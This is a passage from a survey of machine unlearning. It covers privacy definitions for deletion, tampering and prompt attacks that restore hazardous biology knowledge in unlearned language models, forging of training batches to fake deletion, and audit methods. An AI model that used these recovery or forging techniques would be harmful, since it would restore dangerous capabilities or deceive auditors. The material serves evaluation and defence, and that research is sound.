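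The median always reveals somebody's value, so a sceptic could blame the choice of statistic. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore look for a task that a hospital can do privately once, but not if it also honours deletion requests. In a small version, the hospital's records cover four conditions. One real patient has diabetes and another has lupus. An attacker has planted twelve fake records for each condition and can request their deletion. The hospital publishes the number of conditions whose record count leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes this number by at most one, so a little random noise is enough to protect everyone in a single release. The table leaves out the noise to show the mechanism.

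| Attacker's request | Asthma | Diabetes | Epilepsy | Lupus | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 12 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Delete two asthma records | 10 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Delete one more asthma record | 9 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Delete two diabetes records | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Delete one more diabetes record | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 0 |

After two deletions, a condition's count leaves a remainder of 2 only if a real patient has the condition. The number stays at 0 for asthma and rises to 1 for diabetes, so the attacker learns that a real patient has diabetes. The third deletion restores the original remainder, and the attacker moves on to the next condition.

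Noise would hide the answer about a single condition, so with n conditions the attacker asks about large groups. Deleting two fake records for every condition in a group makes the published number approximate how many of those conditions real patients have. About n well-chosen groups are enough to reconstruct nearly all the real data, unless the error in each answer is at least on the order of √n. Making a single release private requires an error of only about 1/ε. With 10,000 conditions and ε = 0.1, that is about 10, ignoring constants, whereas stopping the attack requires about 100. The hospital could add that much noise, but its statistics would then be too inaccurate for the task.

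This attack requires 3n² planted records, or 300 million for 10,000 conditions. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues reduce the number drastically by changing the task. They fix the group questions in advance, and the number of special marker records in the dataset determines which batch of questions the hospital answers, so the attacker can step through the batches by deleting markers. The number of markers must grow with n, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. This holds for a looser δ than is usual in differential privacy; for a stricter δ, the attacker needs more than about log(1/δ)/ε² records.

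No hospital would set itself such a task, but the theorem covers every algorithm that solves it accurately, so better engineering cannot remove the leak. It also means that a definition cannot guarantee safety for people whose data remains if perfect retraining satisfies it. This limit applies to the definitions of Ginart, Guo, Sekhari and their colleagues, the simulator repair and deletion-as-control. Deletion-as-confidentiality avoids it, but also rules out publishing an exact sum.

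The paper also gives a more natural example, a program that sorts numbers into two clusters and publishes the average of each. When the attacker deletes one of its own high numbers, the upper average drops, and a number near the boundary may move from the lower cluster to the upper one. If exactly one number moves, the change in the lower average reveals that number. In simulations on two kinds of random data, this attack exposed other people's numbers several times per run.

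### A definition for the undeleted

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a new definition, again with a simulator. It receives the first published output, A(D), and the values of the deleted records, y₁ to y_k. From these alone it has to imitate the whole series of outputs that the hospital publishes as the deletions come in:

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, y_k)).

If it can, someone who watches every update learns nothing about the remaining patients beyond what the first output and the deleted records revealed. Stronger versions let the attacker choose each deletion after seeing the previous update. In the published version of the paper, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues suggest strengthening the definition further to cover an attacker who starts looking only after some deletions have happened.

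The average stay from the previous section passes, because anyone who knows the old average, the number of patients and the departing patient's stay can calculate the new average without the hospital's help. A message board passes because the new board is the old one minus a post. The median fails, because knowing that it was nine days and that a nine-day patient left is not enough to determine w. For a sum, the hospital can also add noise once, at the start, and then subtract each departing patient's exact value. The remaining patients keep the protection of differential privacy, and the error does not grow with the number of departures. The same approach works for any method that needs only a modest number of sums over the data, including the learning algorithms in Cao and Yang's original 2015 paper.

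The definition does not require the hospital to delete anything. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues point out that a hospital could comply by publishing the exact median once and ignoring every later request. The hospital therefore has to pair the definition's promise with one to the people who leave, and the two promises can conflict, as they do for an exact median. A hospital could keep both by training its classifier with differential privacy and not updating it, as long as few patients withdrew and it could accept the loss of accuracy. If it retrains a neural network after each withdrawal and releases the result, the paper provides no guarantee for the patients who remain.

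## The case for trying to bring the capability back

The developer in the virology case has no forget set, so it can't use the definitions in the last two sections. People who favour elicitation tests think this matters less than it seems, because a regulator mainly wants to know whether somebody with the published weights could get serious help with a dangerous virus. The direct way to find out is to have capable people try to get that help.

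In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test language models under attacks at least as severe as those expected after release, much as engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load. Tests that use only prompts fall short of this standard because anyone who downloads a model can also change its weights. Even when users can reach a model only through an interface, testers can't try every prompt, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. The worst answer they find is therefore only a lower bound on how bad the answers can get.

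With open weights, the best attacker matters more than the average one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), writing for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person can strip a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else. They therefore want pre-release tests to trigger precautions at lower levels of capability for open models than for closed ones.

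According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no results from model tampering tests, which try to elicit capabilities by changing a model's weights or activations rather than only its input.

### Prompts, activations and weights

The table orders the tests by how much access they require. The compute figures come from Che and colleagues' experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model.

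| Access | What the tester changes | Computing used | Who has this access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The wording, language or examples in the input | None for a prompt written by hand, up to 25,600 runs of the model for an automated search | Any user |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes on the way to an answer | 600 runs, plus 600 calculations of how to adjust the change | Anyone with the weights |
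| Weights, by pruning | The least important 15% of the weights, which become zero | 224 runs | Anyone with the weights |
| Weights, by fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | 1 to 50 training steps | Anyone with the weights, and customers of a developer that sells fine-tuning |

Fine-tuning requires the most access but very little compute. Some automated prompt searches also need the model's weights, but any user can then type in the resulting prompt.

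Simple changes to a prompt can raise a model's score after unlearning. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods by translating questions, rewording them or adding a few solved questions from another subject before them. The largest increase, 1,750%, came from translating the cybersecurity questions in WMDP into Farsi, which raised one model's score from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. The original 1.0% looks much more like refusal than ignorance, because the model almost never chose an option, and when it did, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 47% for the model before unlearning.

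Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) automated the search for prompts in *REBEL*. A second language model rewrites each question many times, a scoring step ranks the replies by how much they reveal, and the second model then varies the prompts that drew the most revealing replies. The search uses up to 4,220 prompts per question. On 100 WMDP biology questions, six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored between 21% and 32% when asked normally. REBEL found a prompt that produced the right answer for between 31% and 93% of the questions, depending on the unlearning method. For the model that went from 32% to 93%, sampling 1,000 answers without adapting the prompt reached only 66%.

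They also used TOFU, a benchmark of made-up authors, with a much smaller model. The highest leak rate there was under 5% for ordinary questions and 60% for REBEL. One unlearned model replied that it couldn't answer when asked which genre an invented author wrote in, but it correctly named Star Wars when a REBEL prompt asked which "universe" his writing enchanted.

These figures probably overstate what a real attacker would learn. REBEL shows the attacking model the true answer and forbids it only from putting that answer in the prompt, so it can include hints, and "universe" is arguably one. The search also stops at the first success, which makes a lucky guess more likely to count when there are only four options. An attacker who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which of 4,220 replies to believe. Still, the search is a good check on a developer's claim that no prompt will bring the knowledge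 out.

Fine-tuning brought back much more. Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models on general web text, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Unlearning had lowered a Llama model's score on WMDP biology from 71.0% to 10.8%, and this training raised it to 72.0%. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reviews another experiment, in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of an unlearned model's hazardous capabilities.

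### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of levels of access. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1,600 passages of hazardous biology as the text to forget. They saved eight versions of the model along the way for each method, and a publicly released model brought the total to 65. They then tested every model against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, and measured the change in its WMDP biology score. Each attack had to work on any question, so it was less likely to succeed by forcing particular answers.

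The table shows the best version from each method. Scores are the fraction of questions answered correctly, except in the last column, which is a test of open-ended conversation scored out of 1.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
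| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

ELM trains a model to imitate one that knows nothing about the forbidden subject. The trained model's score fell to chance, but tampering raised it to 0.71, slightly above the original model's score. Representation rerouting, which diverts the model's activations when a forbidden topic comes up, had the best overall balance of forgetting and usefulness. Tampering raised its score by 40 points, but the best prompt attack raised it by only two, so an evaluator who could only type questions would probably have passed the model.

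Only TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, held up reasonably well. But the model it produced could barely hold a conversation (its conversation score was 0.12), so a developer would have little reason to release it.

Che and colleagues conclude that 16 fine-tuning steps are enough to undo leading methods, though their list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps. The most telling attack used a single step. It trained on 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers and raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 percentage points. One step on harmless papers is unlikely to have taught the models hazardous virology.

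### What tampering says about prompts

Che and colleagues argue that tampering is useful even to a developer that keeps its weights private, because it helps estimate the damage from prompt attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

They compared the best of the five prompt attacks with the better of two fine-tuning approaches, one that changes all the weights and one that trains a small set of added weights (known as LoRA). Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. As a stricter check, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute contributed a prompt attack that the other authors couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

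This is what Che and colleagues mean by a conservative estimate. If fine-tuning raises a model's score to only 0.35, a new prompt attack will probably not raise it further. The estimate can also be far too pessimistic, as it was for representation rerouting, where fine-tuning reached 0.66 and prompts 0.28. A developer with a closed model may reasonably consider such a test too strict. The pattern was also observed in only one family of models and is not guaranteed to hold. It held less well when the subject matter changed, since success on WMDP biology only weakly predicted performance on a different biology test from the Institute.

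Milder forms of tampering were better for ranking models. Changing activations, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to work best on the models that were most vulnerable to prompts. Including tampering attacks among the four predictors modestly improved the correlation between the predicted and actual worst prompt attack, from 0.77 to 0.83.

Rybak and colleagues found a case where such a ranking fails. Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO recovered at similar rates when fine-tuned on WMDP material, yet REBEL extracted 60% of the answers from one and 33% from the other. On TOFU the order was reversed. A certificate for a closed model should therefore include a serious prompt search as well as fine-tuning. This case doesn't refute a correlation measured across 65 models, and the conservative estimate never depended on ranking.

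### Using some of the facts to look for the rest

A sceptical developer could object that fine-tuning a model on virology teaches it virology. If the training text contains the answers, this is a fair objection to relearning tests, which fine-tune an unlearned model and measure how fast the capability returns. For example, *BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that does very well on TOFU but does worse after the model is fine-tuned on the forget set itself. A model that had never seen the forget set would also improve after that fine-tuning.

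Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to avoid this problem. They begin with a definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question and W the weights after unlearning, both treated as random. The information is gone if and only if

I(W; Y) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948, but we can imagine a world where it was 1949 and all the training text said so. If unlearning would produce the same distribution of weights in both worlds, nobody can work out the year from the weights by any method. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the answer carries one bit of information. For somebody to read the right year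 from the weights 90% of the time, the weights would have to contain at least 0.53 bits of information about it.

Zero mutual information, like a proof of indistinguishability, would cover attacks that nobody has invented. But it applies to a fact rather than a set of documents, so even a perfectly retrained reference model can fail it if the retain set also gives the organisation's founding year. The definition also makes sense only for answers that are practically impossible to guess, and anyone can rule out some founding years, such as one a million years ago.

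Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in five steps.

1. They collect facts that the model knows and should lose, chosen so that none of them helps anyone guess another.
2. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V.
3. They apply an unlearning method to both groups.
4. The attacker receives the unlearned weights and the answers in T, and fine-tunes the model on T.
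5. They measure how many questions in V the model now answers correctly.

Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. Four parts (628 questions) made up T, and the fifth made up V. Training on T can undo a general habit of withholding answers, and because the unlearning method treated T and V alike, the answers in V may return too. If those answers are gone rather than withheld, training on T should not bring them back.

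The argument fails if somebody could guess V from T. If two WMDP questions depend on the same property of the same virus, for example, training on one would teach the answer to the other. Deeb and Roger therefore removed WMDP questions that overlapped or tested skills. They also built a dataset of invented people with random birth years, so that there could be no hidden connections between them. After training on T, a model that had seen none of these birth years before scored at most 31.2% on V, not far above guessing.

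They report the results as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training).

The original model also gets the training, because practice with the question format might help any model. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on dates of historical events, general academic knowledge and the filtered WMDP questions, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They looked at settings that reduced the accuracy the model was meant to keep by no more than 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in its original training.

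Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods removed so little because they also had to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. They made one method, RMU, so strong that accuracy on the knowledge it should have kept fell to 25%. Training on T still brought back most of the historical dates, so RMU had mainly damaged other knowledge.

With the invented birthdays, however, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right, so that is close to the lowest possible rate. The model had learned the birthdays in a short round of fine-tuning just before the unlearning, and facts added that late may be much easier to remove than those from the original training. TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach models about its made-up authors, so a good TOFU result may be weak evidence that a method can remove virology knowledge that a model learned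 from thousands of papers.

Deeb and Roger say that suitable T and V groups would be hard to build for a skill such as coding. They seem no easier to build for troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, which would limit the test's use in the virology case. Roger argues in a companion essay, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, that most skills rest on information a developer could remove, such as the syntax of a programming language. That may be right, but his paper with Deeb doesn't test it. He also concedes that removal can't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt or applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose.

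Deeb and Roger also admit that removal may be more than safety requires, since a model whose knowledge was hidden well enough would be safe too. They argue that removal is still the safer target because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist prompts.

### How hard the attacker tries

The value of an elicitation test depends on the attacker's skill, and developers have an incentive not to find the best attack on their own model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that results can depend heavily on training settings and on how testers draw out the capability. Researchers who propose a new defence often report that it survives thousands of fine-tuning steps. But according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

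Hossain and colleagues try to standardise the attacks used in testing. Their toolkit runs nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model and keeping the most damaging one. A scoring model rates replies to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without this condition, the search can produce models that agree to everything but can no longer help, as happened with one model whose general-knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.

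All 21 open-weight models tested, including five with special defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but larger models were no safer in a smaller set of trials. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a related 8-billion-parameter model under the same attack.

TamperBench measures how well models keep refusing, and Hossain and colleagues say they did not focus on methods that try to keep knowledge out of a model. Its results therefore apply mainly to suppression, and for open-weight models they are about as discouraging as they could be. The results also show that a verdict can depend heavily on the attacker's budget. Against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples, adjusting the settings of the Booster defence lowered a Qwen model's score from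 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defences in this experiment still scored at least 0.82. A developer could truthfully report only the first result, and a regulator who didn't ask about the attacker's budget would draw the wrong conclusion.

### Unlearning that mostly holds

By 2026 some methods did much better on the test that Deeb and Roger had proposed. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) first looked at why earlier methods failed. They separated a model's activations on the text to be forgotten into directions, ordered by how much the activations varied along each. A few dominant directions, shared by many different texts, accounted for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly changed these directions, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change.

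In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that n fine-tuning steps recover along a direction with variance σ² is about

1 − exp(−cσ²n),

where c is a constant. An attack that recovers 95% of the change along one direction recovers only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore leave out the dominant directions when they calculate what to unlearn, so that more of the change falls where fine-tuning has trouble reversing it. A more patient attacker would recover more according to this formula, although they also argue that the training signal along minor directions tends to cancel out.

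Their best results build on a technique from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), which also avoids disturbing what harmful and harmless knowledge have in common. The table gives the percentage of held-out questions answered correctly before and after fine-tuning on the other facts.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | General knowledge afterwards |
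|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7, then 54.6 | 26.7, then 49.8 | 52.8 and 45.5 |
| CIR with an older unlearning method | 20.2, then 37.2 | 22.1, then 29.7 | 65.0 and 64.8 |
| The same, avoiding dominant directions | 25.9, then 31.6 | 22.8, then 26.4 | 64.7 and 64.5 |

The last column gives pre-attack scores for two models, one that unlearned cybersecurity and one that unlearned biology. In the bottom row, the biology score stays within two points of guessing after the attack, and the model keeps almost all of its general knowledge. This is a change from 2024, when Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% from every method. The cybersecurity score remains about seven points above guessing. The improvement over CIR alone also appeared in two other models of similar size.

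These results would not yet be enough for the virology developer. The questions test separate facts but not skills, and Xiao and colleagues did not test the models against clever prompts or quantisation. They warn developers not to treat resistance to relearning as a complete guarantee of safety.

The inventors of these methods also ran the attacks. *RepSelect* (2026), which reports another method that withstands ordinary fine-tuning, includes an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. This attack recovered less of the capability than ordinary fine-tuning did in every setting, and *RepSelect* concludes that knowing how the defence works gives an attacker no advantage. But an attacker who knows the defence can still use ordinary fine-tuning, so the worse result is more likely due to a weak attack than to a strong defence.

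## The case for certifying the procedure instead of the model

A developer who can't build a retrained reference or rule out a better attack can still tell an auditor how they made the model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a claim about the procedure is the only claim about unlearning an auditor can check. Different training data can produce the same model, so the weights alone can't show which data the developer used.

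### Two datasets, one model

Suppose a hospital predicts a patient's length of stay by multiplying a severity score by a single weight, w. It starts with w = 1 and trains on small batches of patients in the usual way for a model that minimises squared error. For each patient in a batch, it computes a correction, (actual stay − w × severity) × severity, then adds a tenth of the average correction to w.

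| Batch | Patient | Severity | Days in hospital | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| First | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | C | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | D | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Both batches have an average correction of 2, so w becomes 1.2 either way. If patient A later wants her data removed, the hospital can leave the model unchanged and say that it trained on C and D, which is consistent with w = 1.2. The batches match for only one step, though. At w = 1.2 the averages are 1.8 and 1.5, so the hospital would need new substitutes the next time A's record came up.

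Thudi and colleagues call this substitution forging. It is much harder in a real network because the substitutes have to match the correction to every weight at once. Large batches help because their averages lie close to the population average. If σ² is the total variance of one example's correction, the probability that the average over b examples is more than r from the population average is at most σ²/(br²). Thudi and colleagues use this bound to prove that, as batches grow without limit, two datasets drawn from the same population can almost certainly forge each other to any tolerance above zero.

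To carry out the attack, a dishonest developer goes through each training step that used the unwanted example, draws many batches from the remaining data, and keeps the one whose update comes closest to the original. If the example came up once in each of ten passes through the data, and the developer tries 100 batches each time, the forgery takes 1,000 batch updates. On a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, the weights after a forged update were only about 10⁻⁶ from the weights after the real one, in straight-line distance.

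### The reply about distributions

A defender of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability can answer that the definition compares probabilities over many runs and doesn't classify any single set of weights as "unlearned". It requires models that training could reach either with or without the patient's notes, because if every model revealed its dataset, no procedure could meet the definition with a small ε. Forging therefore undermines only looser definitions that accept any weights retraining could have produced, since they would let a developer do nothing and claim success.

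Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could also forge the distribution by sampling the remaining data in proportions that make the full range of training histories match the original. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the definition compares the unlearned model with the output of a named training procedure, and a procedure with batches chosen to imitate the deleted data isn't the one the developer named.

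Their practical conclusion still holds, because an auditor receives one model, not a distribution of models. Since ε is a property of the algorithm, a model that went through a certified procedure could have exactly the same weights as one that nobody touched. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified unlearning offers rigorous guarantees, but also want a check that the developer ran the certified algorithm. For example, a theorem about noisy fine-tuning doesn't protect a patient's data if the hospital left out the noise.

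### Evidence that the developer ran it

Some procedures reduce the computation needed for deletion, so a developer has less reason to cheat. The best known is SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. The developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. When a patient withdraws, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held her notes. The deletion is exact because the other models were not trained on them.

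With ten equal shards, one deletion takes about a tenth of the computation of full retraining. Ten deletions spread over all ten shards take as much as full retraining, unless the developer processes them together with other deletions. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which can make it less accurate. The hospital could probably accept these drawbacks. The virology developer would gain nothing even if it had a list of hazardous documents, because every shard would contain some of them.

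The auditor still has to find out whether the retraining happened. One form of evidence is a training log, or "proof of learning", which contains saved copies of the weights, the batches used between them and the training settings. The auditor loads one saved copy, repeats the training that followed it and compares the result with the next copy. Checking every step this way means repeating all of the training. The log also takes up storage. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes 16 gigabytes and a thousand copies take 16 terabytes.

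These logs were designed to prove ownership against a thief who had only the finished model. Thudi and colleagues point out that the suspect in a deletion dispute is the developer, who already has a genuine log and needs to alter only the steps that involved the deleted data.

Whether an auditor would notice a forged update depends on how exactly training can be repeated. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so honest reruns usually differ slightly and the auditor has to allow for some error. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the errors from honest reruns and from forgery on four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forged updates were off by at least 10,000 times the honest error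 in two common number formats and by about 100 times in a coarser one, so an auditor who had measured the honest error would catch them.

A single patient's record is a harder case. When the forger replaced only one example in a batch of 100 and the model used the coarsest format, the forged error was sometimes no larger than the honest one. But the forger has to succeed every time the record comes up, and in these experiments the quality of the forgeries varied greatly during training.

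Setting the tolerance is also tricky. Suliman and colleagues give the example of an auditor who measures honest errors of about 10⁻⁸ on one graphics card and uses that as the limit. An honest developer who trained on a different card could be off by 10⁻⁶ and fail. The honest error fell to zero when they used the original hardware and software with settings that fix the order of operations, so an auditor with access to the developer's own machines can set a much stricter tolerance.

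Zhang and colleagues also found that a dishonest provider can cheat some verification schemes. Their version of forging, as Suliman and colleagues describe it, replaces each deleted example with the most similar remaining one in the same class. This version performed about as well as the original attack, so the same careful auditor would usually catch it.

Some theory also favors the auditor. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, for several kinds of model, data points able to imitate a given update are extremely rare. In linear regression, for example, halving the tolerance roughly halves the volume of space in which such points lie. They conclude that a forger would have to use unusual data, which statistical tests could in principle detect.

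Cryptographic proofs let an auditor check a computation without repeating it. In 2022 Eisenhofer and colleagues proposed applying them to unlearning, using a type of short proof that anyone can check quickly. The developer commits to a dataset by publishing a digital fingerprint of it, then proves that it ran a stated algorithm on that dataset. The auditor never has to see the patients' records. But producing a proof usually takes far more computing than the calculation it covers, which may be acceptable for a small classifier but is a serious obstacle for a large language model.

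Thudi and colleagues note that even a perfect proof of this kind is not enough, because a developer can run the computation correctly on forged batches. The auditor also needs some control over where the data came from and how the developer chose each batch. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines cryptographic proofs with defences against two known ways of searching for forged batches. Publishing a fingerprint of the data before training would stop a developer from inventing patients later, but not from picking convenient batches of real ones.

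### Never training on the data

For a capability, the procedural route is to keep the relevant text out of the training data. The text the filter removes also gives the virology developer a forget set. Filtering only works before training, so a developer with a finished model would have to retrain from scratch.

In the main experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Their strong filter dropped every document with at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training,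 and the models did as well on tests of other knowledge as one trained on unfiltered data.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the test. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, nearly twice chance. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version.

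O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Unlearning had failed within 16 steps in many of the models in the previous section. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards the team had added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those other safeguards but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to release.

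Some attacks still worked. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well, so an attacker with a search engine could supply what the filter had removed. Adding representation rerouting (also called circuit breaking) blocked this attack, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Tampering with activations also raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice test, though not on the version with separate answers.

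The models were fairly weak, since even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on WMDP biology. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is a small budget, because anyone who can run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good training data, and mention that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

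Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard costs under $100 in computing if the attacker already has the data. They ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with little change for other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the performance, at a cost of at most about $80 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

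The removed sequences came from a public database, so the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues hope for would not have slowed an attacker. Hazardous virology that exists only in scattered papers and specialists' knowledge would be harder to collect. A filter's strength therefore depends partly on how easily outsiders can obtain the text it removed, and an attestation could reasonably include an assessment of this.

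Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents may help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

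Their fine-tuning results are less dramatic. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as many medical tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, one of the methods that did poorly in the previous section. The factor was only 1.5 for document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used. Rathi and Radford tuned the attack separately for each model and used smaller models and a much broader subject, any of which might explain the difference. Filtering may not give a tenfold advantage in general.

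A related approach lets the model learn the subject but confines the knowledge to a chosen group of weights, which the developer deletes before release. *DETER* (2026) notes that one such method, SGTM, can outperform filtering when the labels for the unwanted text are imperfect. According to Maiwald and colleagues, one training run can also produce both a model with the capability, for trusted users, and a model without it.

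The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small share of the documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

A filtering certificate would state the filtering rule, how much text it removed, how often it made mistakes, and that the developer trained the model on the rest. Developers were disclosing much less than this in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues list several frontier developers that mentioned filtering harmful content, and report that none gave precise details of what it filtered, how it did so, how much it removed, or how it evaluated the result.

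### Distillation after unlearning

A developer with a finished model may not have to sort through all its training data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose removing the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then training a second model to imitate the resulting model. Developers already use this kind of imitation, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models.

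One of their experiments is also good evidence for the procedural view. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave practically identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only to imitate the English-only one, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Because all three behaved alike before the fine-tuning, comparing their outputs would not have revealed which one still had Korean in its weights, but their training histories would have.

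Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. Their method, UNDO, sets

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise,

where α controls how much of the old model survives and β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one. At α = 0 nothing changes, while α = 1 wipes out the old weights completely. A larger α gives more protection against relearning but makes the repair longer.

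At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. These figures come from small language and arithmetic models, though Lee and colleagues also report better resistance on WMDP. Needing so few labels would matter most to the virology developer, who has no list of hazardous documents. The compute savings are modest for a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

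The result also depends on the first step, because the new model copies whatever the unlearned model's outputs still reveal. In the arithmetic experiment, the copy was less robust when RMU had unlearned the original poorly. In the main tests, α never went above 0.8, so the new model always kept part of the old weights. A developer could truthfully certify that it had followed the procedure and cite the relearning results, but it would have no proof that the procedure removes the information.

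### Evidence made to order

Procedural evidence is useful only if it covers the system people use. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose a statistic that providers could use to show users that a deletion took place. For each token of an answer, the provider subtracts the log probability under the unlearned model from the log probability under the original model, then averages the differences. This average gap should be large for deleted data and near zero for everything else. An audit score gives the probability that a randomly chosen deleted example has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

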